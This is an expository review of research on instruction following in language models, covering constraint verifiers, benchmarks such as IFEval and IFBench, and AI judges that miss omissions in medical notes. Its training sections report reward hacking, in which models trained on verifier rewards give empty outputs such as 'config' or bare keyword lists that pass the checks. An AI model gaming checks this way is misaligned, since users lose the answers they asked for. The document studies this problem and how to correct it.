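In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions, with and without trivial bans such as "no commas" or "no 'the'". Llama 3.1 8B avoided commas in 99.2% of its responses and Qwen 2.5 7B in 97.5%, but the responses contained much less. Asked how vaccines work, Qwen normally gave a seven-step explanation of 402 words. When "the" was banned, it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words.

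Judges saw both responses side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average rating fell by between 17% for Mistral 7B and 48% for Qwen 2.5. (The paper reports a range of 14% to 48%, but the 14% comes from another judge.) Ratings from ten people who didn't know which response was which fell by similar amounts: 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen. The short paragraph still answers the question about vaccines, so it loses a defining constraint only if the user needed the missing detail.

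Ordinary instructions can have a similar effect. Qwen's average response fell from 448 words to 113 when it was told not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" The instruction also told it to start directly with the first substantive sentence, which a model might take as a request to be brief.

The models could often write a longer answer that obeyed the ban. When Llama answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban, its responses were 96% as long as the unrestricted ones, compared with 49% when the ban was in the prompt from the start. The figures were 91% and 52% for Mistral, and 59% and 13% for Qwen. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues infer that the model plans a short answer as soon as it processes the ban. However, the rewrite prompt also included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the original prompt lacked. It is unclear how much of the recovery that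 instruction explains.

In one study, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted response and looked for them in the restricted one, which contained only 49.8% of them. This overstates the loss, because two unrestricted responses to the same question would also differ in their claims, and the study had no second unrestricted response for comparison. With bullet points banned, Mistral's responses were slightly longer than its unrestricted ones and one AI judge rated them more thorough, yet they contained only 59% of the unrestricted responses' claims.

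The researchers' evidence of planning comes from probes trained to predict the length of a response from the model's internal state just before the first word. The probes explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length, and did best in the models that lost the most detail. But the training data mixed prompts with and without bans, so a probe could predict a short response just by detecting a ban. This shortcut would work best in the models where bans shorten responses most. So the probes don't show that the model has planned a length. To show that, they would have to predict which of two responses under the same ban will be longer.

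The same probes failed on two base models, which have had no instruction tuning, but the shortcut would also fail there if bans had little effect on length. The ratings are more informative. Bans raised the base Qwen model's rating by 7% and lowered the tuned model's by 48%, which suggests that tuning made Qwen far more fragile. Tuning made much less difference for Mistral, where bans lowered the base model's rating by 11% and the tuned model's by 17%.

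A formatting rule can also lead a model to give the wrong answer. Mittal reports that o4-mini's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 93% to 27% when the prompt included a formatting rule, but the two figures come from different tasks.

| Arithmetic task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, no formatting rule | 93.3% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| One problem with a rule | 85.9% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
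| Three problems with a rule | 26.7% | 76.7% | 64.4% |
| Five problems with a rule | 53.7% | 77.8% | 61.1% |

The 93% is for a single problem without a rule, and the 27% is for three problems with a rule. For a single problem, the rule lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points. Nobody tested three problems without a rule, so the table can't show how much of the larger drop is due to the extra problems. Strangely, o4-mini did twice as well on five problems as on three. The scoring program takes the last number in the response as the answer, which works better for one problem than for several. A formatting rule lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and made almost no difference on trivia, so the effect is real but moderate.

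### Reminders, plans and retries

Mittal also tested a prompt that put the formatting rule under a capitalised heading at the top and ended with a reminder to follow the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% in every condition. This was higher than with the original prompts that had no second task, which suggests that the reminder was not the only improvement. The new prompt also dropped the original writing task, which gave the model less to do and made it clear what the rule applied to.

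A second experiment tested the reminder more fairly by comparing prompts with and without it. The prompts contained one, two, three or five rules and up to three arithmetic problems. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that followed every rule by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Its effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each condition had only about ten prompts, so much of that variation may be chance. Mittal concludes that reminders work for single rules and become unreliable as rules accumulate, but the results are equally compatible with a small effect in every condition.

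Restating the rules may work better than alluding to them. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark of conversations about images in which users set formatting rules at different points. Repeating all the rules at the end of the prompt raised the share that models followed by 22.3 points on average. The model then doesn't have to find the rules, which is rarely a problem in a short prompt. Changing the rules' format seems to help less. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared formats including plain text, prose and tables in five models. According to Kutomanov's summary, once there were 80 rules, almost every response broke at least one, whatever the format.

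Vasileva tested planning on three models by telling them to plan before writing, and compared this with a prompt of matching length that didn't mention a plan. The fitted curves for the two versions are

with a plan: 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1)
without a plan: 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1)

At k = 8, both give 64%. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 always produced the plan and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 56% of the time, so the models weren't simply ignoring the instruction. A larger output allowance did help DeepSeek without a plan, moving the point at which its all-constraints rate fell below 50% from three constraints to five.

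Planning may still help when a model would otherwise skip part of the work. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* gave models up to 300 questions per prompt to answer in an order that jumps around the list. Structured prompts, including one that asked for a plan first, raised the share of steps that models attempted from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy rose only from 2% to 22%. CSE's constraints mostly demand precision, which a plan doesn't provide. Its results are therefore weak evidence against listing the requirements of an ordinary request, where the danger is that the model overlooks one.

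Having the model check and revise its own response helped a little more. Self-correction raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus. Vasileva also gave three other models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met all the constraints. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, at least one would succeed with probability

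1 − (1 − p)⁵

If each of five texts independently has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, a gain of 47 points. The largest gains Vasileva measured were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 this calculation predicts. The five texts almost always differed, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

Both methods let models handle one or two more constraints before the all-constraints rate fell below 50%. Retrying, however, requires someone or something to recognise which of the five attempts succeeded. CSE checks every constraint with a program, which most people asking for a fish restaurant or a vegetarian menu don't have.

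## Programs that check constraints, and models trained to satisfy them

A *verifier* is a program that checks one constraint and returns pass or fail. It takes very little compute and always returns the same result for the same text, so researchers can score thousands of responses without a person or an AI judge. Developers also use verifiers as rewards in training. In both roles, a verifier can check only what someone could write a program to test, which is usually the form of a response and not whether it answers the request.

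### From prompt to pass or fail

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They chose 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as using no commas, writing at least 400 words or putting the whole output in JSON. Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one to three of these instructions. A program then checks whether the response follows each instruction, for example by counting the words or comparing the ending with a required phrase.

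One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and calls for the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so "I don't know" would pass. The sample response that Zhou and colleagues print does give a name, a city and a year.

Let v(y, c) be 1 if response y meets constraint c, and 0 if it doesn't. For N prompts, where prompt i has mᵢ constraints, the two rates already used for CSE are

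per-constraint rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ v(yᵢ, cᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ mᵢ

all-constraints rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ Πⱼ v(yᵢ, cᵢⱼ)

In 2023, GPT-4 had a per-constraint rate of 83.6% and an all-constraints rate of 76.9%.

Those are *strict* rates. A strict check can fail a response over a trifle, for example when a model puts the required ending "P.S. I do like the cake" in bold and the asterisks spoil the match. For the *loose* rates, the program tries eight versions of the response and accepts the constraint if any version passes:

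v_loose(y, c) = max { v(T₁(y), c), …, v(T₈(y), c) }

The eight versions are the original response and the results of removing its asterisks, its first line, its last line, or any combination of these. Loose scoring can also pass a response that should fail. Suppose the limit is 50 words and the response has 55, the last six of which are the line about the cake. The response meets the limit without that line and has the right ending with it, so it passes both checks, although no single version would.

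By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new types, and most of its requests come from real chatbot conversations. The new constraints are harder and stranger. One requires ten palindromes, another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and two forbid answering the request.

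*STAIF* (2026) gives all four rates for two models on both tests, in percent:

| | All constraints, strict | All constraints, loose | Per constraint, strict | Per constraint, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| IFEval, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 | 38.7 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| IFBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.7 | 43.5 | 42.3 | 46.8 |

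The four rates differ from one another far less than the two benchmarks do, partly because no IFBench prompt has more than two constraints. Newer models do much better on IFBench. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports 73.7 for its own model, 73.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and 59.9 for GLM-5.3 Flash. The top IFEval scores are close to the maximum. In November 2026, the highest score in LLM Reference's *IFEval* ranking was 96.8, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranked second.

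Artificial Analysis, a popular site for comparing models, lists IFBench in *All evaluations*. Yoon, Seo and colleagues point out that the site rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute that developed IFBench, reported that most tests in the site's index become too easy within about six months, but that IFBench had not.

### Ten versions of the same prompt

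A high score on a fixed set of prompts doesn't guarantee the same result when a user words the request differently. Dong, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) with IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra constraint, and three change a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

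Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest open model in the test, had the largest relative drop in score, 61.8%. It passed 58.0% of the original prompts and 22.2% of the sets of ten. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to 78.4%.

IFEval++ shows that passing one prompt is weak evidence that a model will pass similar ones. These figures don't mean that a small rewording cuts a model's accuracy by more than half, because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one, as with long lists of constraints. If a model passed each prompt in a set independently at its original rate, GPT-5 would pass all ten 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰) and Qwen3-0.6B 0.4% of the time. Both did better than that, so the drop alone is not evidence that the variants were harder. Rewording also lowered scores the least of the three kinds of change. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% when the variants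 added a constraint.

Verifiers can also help fix the problem they measure. Dong and colleagues let a model try each prompt several times and used the checking program to find a response that passed. With three attempts, Qwen3-4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model, did with one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor IFEval++ assesses the task itself, and they argue that a response must meet its constraints to follow the whole prompt. That is true, but meeting the constraints doesn't show how well a response does the task.

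### Scoring a menu with lamb in it

Suppose the earlier request for a vegetarian dinner menu also asked for exactly three courses, a title in capitals, no prices and at most 200 words. "Vegetarian" is still the defining constraint. Response A is a menu centred on roast lamb that meets the other four constraints. Response B is vegetarian but has six courses, no title, prices throughout and 350 words. Response C is vegetarian and breaks only the rule about prices.

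| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | no | yes | yes |
| Other constraints met | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Per-constraint rate | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| All-constraints rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gated score | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The per-constraint rate prefers the lamb to the rambling vegetarian menu and treats it as equal to response C, which the user could fix by deleting the prices. The all-constraints rate gives all three responses zero. A *gated* score multiplies the per-constraint rate by the result for the defining constraint d:

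gated score = v(y, d) · (1/m) · Σⱼ v(y, cⱼ)

This ranks the responses as the user would. Giving the defining constraint a heavier weight would work less well. If "vegetarian" has weight w and the other four constraints share the rest, A scores 1 − w and B scores w, so B ranks higher only when "vegetarian" outweighs the other four combined. Even at w = 0.6, the lamb response scores 40%.

The gate works only if someone specifies which constraint is defining and there is a reliable way to check it. A program could search the menu for the names of meats, but it would reject a salad of lamb's lettuce and accept a risotto with Parmesan, which contains calf rennet. A wrong verdict on the gate takes away a response's whole score, rather than the fifth it would lose for a wrong verdict on the title.

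ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions from Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, comes close to a gate. Each instruction has a list of yes-or-no questions, 5,306 in all, and some questions depend on others. If r(q) is the answer to question q, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the adjusted answer is

r′(q) = r(q) · Πₚ r(p), for every question p that q depends on

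The final score is the share of adjusted answers that are yes. One instruction asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so the description should be in Chinese. A model that writes it in English gets no credit for any part of the description, however good it is.

If the menu's four minor constraints depended on "vegetarian", this rule would give A zero and B 20%, as the gate does. But ComplexBench has dependencies only where an instruction contains a choice between branches or a sequence of tasks. The menu's constraints all apply together, so A would keep its 80%. The benchmark has a separate question about whether a response completes the basic task, but in a case like this the answer doesn't affect the scores for the other constraints.

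When an instruction sets a sequence of tasks, every question about one task depends on the questions about the task before it. A formatting slip in the first task can therefore lose the model credit for the second. These dependencies follow the order of the tasks, which isn't always their order of importance. They also make hard instructions look harder, because the scoring rule counts one failure several times. This explains some of the gap between GPT-4's score of 0.88 on instructions whose constraints all applied together and its 0.68 on instructions that combined sequences with branches.

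For 500 pairs of responses, scores with dependencies agreed with human raters about which response was better 61.4% of the time, slightly more than the 57.4% without them. Programs could decide only 17% of the questions in the same validation set, and an AI judge had to answer the rest.

### Full marks for five numbers

The ice rink prompt shows that a response could pass the constraint check without answering the request. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues showed that leading models produce such responses. They ran current models on IFBench and recorded the loose all-constraints rate. Three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then ignored the added constraint and rated how well each response answered the request, on a scale from 1 to 10.

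Given one of the requests alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that scored 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," with a trailing comma. The judges gave this response 2.00, but the verifier passed it because it contains five numbers. The response satisfied an arbitrary constraint and left out everything the user wanted to know.

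Models with higher constraint scores tended to give lower-quality answers. All the models in the comparison got high ratings for the requests alone, so the high scorers weren't poor at answering questions. Adding the constraint lowered the ratings most for the models that were best at meeting constraints.

Some of this trade-off is unavoidable on IFBench. An explanation will be worse if every word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and the judges had no reason to make allowances for that. A model that obeys an instruction to ignore the request must also get a low rating. But a model can easily answer a request while meeting a requirement for five numbers, so the constraint can't excuse that response.

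The comparison between models can't show what caused the pattern, but one possible cause is training models to satisfy programs that check constraints. The open OLMo 3 family allows a partial test because its developers released versions from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning that included verifiable constraints. In all three matched pairs, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. That stage also trained the models on other tasks, so the constraints may not be the only cause.

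### The same check as a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to each prompt, programs score them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For a prompt with n constraints, the reward in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues is the share that the response meets:

r_ver(c, y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ v(y, cᵢ)

The request x doesn't appear in this formula, so training can produce *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward while getting worse at what the reward was meant to encourage.

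When Pyatkin and colleagues introduced IFBench, they found that training a model to satisfy checkable constraints can make its answers worse in other ways. Their training raised the IFBench score of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer had to be at least 972 words long and include "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and five uses of "interview". The trained model repeated those words in bold and never mentioned flowers. When the team added a learned reward model's score to the training reward, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6 but the IFBench score fell to 30.

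The October 2026 study repeated the experiment with five model configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without extended reasoning, and Tülu 3. Training used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93. Average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell in all five configurations.

Quality fell most, by 2.05 points, on prompts where the untrained model had failed the check and the trained model passed. It still fell by 1.26 points where both passed. One prompt asks what a piece of Python code does and forbids using any word more than five times. The untrained model gave a short, sensible explanation that met the constraint and scored 7 for quality. The trained model answered only "config". Both responses earn the full reward, and the one-word answer is safer because it can't exceed the limit on repeated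 words.

### A reward that also fits the request

Yoon and colleagues propose a correction called Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF). In the Bayes decomposition used earlier for typical answers, the verifier reward stands in for how well the constraint fits the response but leaves out how likely the response is given the request alone. CALIF estimates that likelihood with a frozen copy of the model from before training. Given only the request, the copy computes the response's log-likelihood ℓ, averaged over tokens as in the automated deletion test for translations.

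A response that ignores the request tends to have a low log-likelihood. When asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the model gave an explanation with a log-likelihood of −1.25 before training. After training only on verifiers, the programs that check constraints, it wrote one vague sentence about objects near the speed of light and then "Every sentence ends with an emoji." That response had a log-likelihood of −5.05.

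Simply adding likelihood to the reward causes a different kind of reward hacking. Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself, because repetition makes text more predictable and so raises its likelihood. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within a range, which it sets separately for each prompt. Before training, the frozen model responds once to the request with its constraints and once without them. The log-likelihoods of those two responses, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, mark the ends of the range:

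reward = r_ver, if ℓ < ℓ₀
reward = r_ver + 0.1, if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r_ver > 0
reward = 0, if ℓ > ℓ₁

Below ℓ₀, the response fits the request less well than the untrained model's own attempt under the same constraints. It keeps its credit for the constraints but gets no bonus. Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it fits the request at least as well as that attempt, and it earns the bonus provided it meets at least one constraint. Above ℓ₁, it is more predictable than an ordinary unconstrained answer, which suggests padding or repetition, so it loses everything. (If ℓ₀ happens to be higher than ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and the reward is r_ver up to ℓ₁ and zero beyond it.)

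Suppose the prompt has one constraint, ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.8. The response "config", at −6, passes the check and earns 1. A proper explanation at −1.1 earns 1.1 if it passes and 0 if it breaks the constraint. A stock phrase repeated forty times, at −0.3, earns 0 even if it passes. Even a bonus of 0.1 matters because the training algorithm compares eight responses to the same prompt with one another. When all eight pass, only the bonus can separate "config" from the explanation.

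With CALIF, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 34.64 and quality stayed level at 4.59. That is about 43% of the gain from verifiers alone, without the loss of quality. The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each boundary contributes:

| Reward | All-constraints rate, loose (%) | Quality (1–10) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
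| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower boundary | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper boundary | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

The usual way to limit such damage is a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. When the researchers made this penalty strong enough to preserve quality, constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.0%.

CALIF also performed well on three other benchmarks, including ComplexBench, that grade responses against written criteria. It beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on verifiers alone beat them in 14.

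All the quality scores come from AI judges, and the training experiments used only one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge's instructions include depth and creativity, which may favour longer responses, and CALIF's responses are much longer than those from verifier training. Length can't fully explain the ratings, because the likelihood bonus without boundaries produced the longest responses and the lowest ratings. It is also clear without a judge that "config" is a bad explanation. The judge matters more for smaller differences and for accuracy. It gave 7 out of 10 to a CALIF response that wrongly attributes slowing time and growing mass to the formula for adding velocities.

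CALIF preserves the answer that the untrained model would normally give, which is a drawback when that answer is wrong. If a model usually recommends walking to the car wash, that reply already has a high likelihood, so CALIF doesn't discourage it. Problems can also arise when the user states the defining constraint. If a user asks for dishes without nuts and the untrained model ignores the ban in its reference response, ℓ₀ reflects a typical list with nuts. A correct list may then fall below ℓ₀ and miss the bonus, though it would still get credit from the verifier. The arbitrary constraints in these experiments rarely change the substance of a good answer, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

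### Scoring the task along with the constraints

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach and includes the answer's content in the score. Each of the 784 tasks in its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, requires a document, and most supply an outline with constraints on particular sections. For example, in a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, trace the event's origins and discuss its importance to the sport. Programs check the language and count the uses of "tournament". An AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, checks the two content requirements and reads only the section they apply to.

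If S is the share of outline requirements that the document meets and B is the share of all its other constraints, the score is

score = 0.1 · S + 0.9 · B

Under Goldstein and colleagues' formula, a response that meets every formatting constraint without a meaningful document can score well above zero, because B includes the language and the word count as well as the content. They write that such a response scores close to zero. Suppose every section has the same four constraints as the one on history. A document with the right headings and, under each, a line of German nonsense containing "tournament" three times would score 0.1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55. It would score 1 with verifiers alone, so the formula is still a clear improvement. For training, it may be enough that a real answer scores higher than nonsense.

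The training results support that. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT tasks and, separately, on IFTrain, the set of verifiable training constraints that accompanies IFBench. With IFTrain, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words, compared with none for LIFT. The comparison is unfair because a document with several sections can hardly be that short, but a version of LIFT without outlines also avoided the collapse in length.

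| Benchmark (%) | Before training | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set helped mainly on tests that resembled it. LIFT gained less than one point on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which don't closely resemble either set. So the evidence that LIFT avoids harm is stronger than the evidence that it teaches models to follow instructions in general.

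Because LIFT ties constraints to sections, it can also test whether requirements elsewhere in a prompt make a given one harder to meet. The researchers kept the number of constraints on a section fixed and added more to the rest of the document, in up to three steps. The section's score fell by about 5.5% per step for GPT-5 nano but by only 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. Extra constraints elsewhere in a document therefore barely affect how well strong models meet a section's own constraints. Constraints on the whole document are harder to meet. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on tasks with an outline and 0.71 on tasks without one, even though the tasks without an outline had far fewer constraints.

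LIFT gives every constraint in B the same weight, so a section that misses its main point loses no more points than one that uses "tournament" only twice. A gate on the content requirements would give the German nonsense a score of zero, provided the judge recognised it as nonsense. In a check of 305 verdicts against human labels, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people had marked as failing.

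## Whether AI judges notice what is missing

A program can count how often a section uses the word "tournament", but it can't check whether the section explains why the tournament matters, so developers leave such questions to an AI judge. AI judges also make mistakes, and omissions are especially hard for them to catch because they have to detect something that isn't in the text.

### Lines missing from a poem

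Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model named (recall, R) with the share of its named lines that really were missing (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

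Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning did best, at 71.2%, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. For comparison, the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code at the same rate. The three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% at finding the insertions in poems and at least 86.2% in code. Their scores for missing lines were 56.9% lower on average. The choice of insertions may explain some of that gap. A reader who has never seen the original can spot a sentence about Hogwarts in a Victorian poem, but finding a missing line requires comparing the two versions.

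Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism makes missing text hard for models to notice. A removed line has no tokens, so the copy has nothing there for the model to attend to. When the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also shows the model where to look, which would make the task easier whatever the cause.

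These scores are out of date. In June 2026, the project website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models. The test is also simpler than a judge's usual job, because the model can compare the copy with the complete original, while a judge has no complete version of the response.

### Medical notes with one fact removed

AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. In three published audits of these notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. The usual automatic check is an AI judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges can detect omissions.

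For this, the team needed notes with a known gap. Notes written by clinicians couldn't serve as the standard because all 98 that the team checked differed materially from their transcripts. The team instead had a model list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match the lists, and then removed, added or altered one fact. About 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed, mostly because it still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a flawed version. The flawed version lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered one in the other 202.

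The eight judge designs are the combinations of three two-way choices. The judge is prompted to check only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing. It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It runs once, or eight times with the answers combined.

*Paired discrimination* measures how often a judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin, with a tie counting as half:

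D = (number of pairs in the right order + ½ · number of ties) / number of pairs

Guessing gives a D of 0.5. Across all eight designs, D was between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions and between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts. The best design put 43% of the omission pairs in the right order and tied on 41%, which gives a D of about 0.63. The same design scored 0.94 on added or altered facts.

In practice, a judge never sees a version of the same note without the omission. *Single-note detection* therefore measures how often the judge flags a note that has an omission. This rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of notes without omissions that the judge flags.

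| What the judge checks and how | D, added or altered | D, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

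The judge in the second row catches 42.3% of the notes that lack an important fact, but it also flags many complete notes. If 30 of every 100 notes lacked an important fact, it would flag about 13 of those 30 and 22 of the 70 complete notes. Only 36% of its flags would be right, compared with 30% if it picked notes at random.

### More flags, but no better separation

Lowering the threshold for flagging a note lets a judge catch more omissions but also causes more false alarms, and a flag is no more informative to the user than before. An improved judge would give flawed and clean notes scores that overlap less. Fox and colleagues measured this overlap as the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen note with an omission worse than a randomly chosen clean one. The probability was between 0.503 and 0.575 for the eight designs, so no threshold could have made any of them useful.

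Most of the attempted remedies changed only how readily the judge reported an omission. Asking about completeness raised detection in every comparison, but it also raised false alarms. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both. Combining eight answers improved D by 0.036 on average, but single-note detection stayed close to the false-alarm rate.

The effect is clearest in a test on other medical texts, which physicians had labelled. Some contained wrong statements, but none had omissions. Telling the judge to look for missing information still raised the share of flawed texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of error-free texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers set the threshold to give 10% false alarms, the judge detected exactly the same share of errors with or without the instruction.

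One change of wording was an exception to the general pattern. A judge that Fox's team already used commercially had an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help, but adding an explicit request to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%, which is still too high for routine use.

The team also tried automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program uses a judge's mistakes to rewrite the prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One optimised prompt raised paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but lowered it by 2.3 points on 47 new ones.

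All these judges had to answer without extended reasoning and within 1,024 tokens, which limits what the results say about current models. With a generous reasoning allowance, D for one plain prompt rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on omissions. It rose for added and altered facts too, so the gap between the two didn't close. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which couldn't run without reasoning, detected about a fifth of the omissions in a single call with false alarms below 4%. That is much better than any of the eight designs managed with the main model. The asymmetry seems to be general, but a judge's usefulness depends on the model and how much it may reason. (In another study, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this asymmetry.)

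### Listing the facts before checking them

The repair replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller questions that each name something to look for. The main version works in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
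3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there, with a second look at any it couldn't find.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. If 30 in 100 notes lack something important, about 80% of its flags would be right.

The last step, deciding from the verdicts which notes to flag, matters as much as the list. One missing fact among 38 lowers a note's average coverage by less than three percentage points, so the more obvious rule of flagging notes with a low average works poorly. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, the rule about critical facts, which works like the gate on "vegetarian" in the menu example, detected 20.6% of omissions. A threshold on the average detected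 7.6% from the same verdicts with the same false-alarm rate.

The second method came from the prompt optimiser. One of its prompts instructed the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each, all in one response. Under the original token limit it performed poorly, with a D of 0.546 on the smaller set. With a limit high enough for the judge to reason, the same prompt gave almost every clean note a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any lower score. By majority vote over three runs, this method detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with 6.2% false alarms. It costs about a tenth as much per note as the pipeline, but it returns only a score and doesn't identify the missing fact as the pipeline does.

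Fox and colleagues gave the list to an ordinary judge that still returned one overall score, to test how much the list itself helps. D rose from 0.570 to 0.634, about a third of the way to the 0.786 that a simpler pipeline reached by checking each fact separately. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the separate checks, though the result with the list is from a single run.

In 57 notes, the removed fact still appeared elsewhere, usually under a different heading. The pipeline flagged none of these notes and the optimised prompt flagged four. Fox and colleagues treat this as an open problem, since a doctor may look only under the proper heading. For most requests, though, an answer that gives the required information in an unexpected place has not left it out. Without these notes, the pipeline's detection rate is 30.5% and the optimised prompt's is 44.1%.

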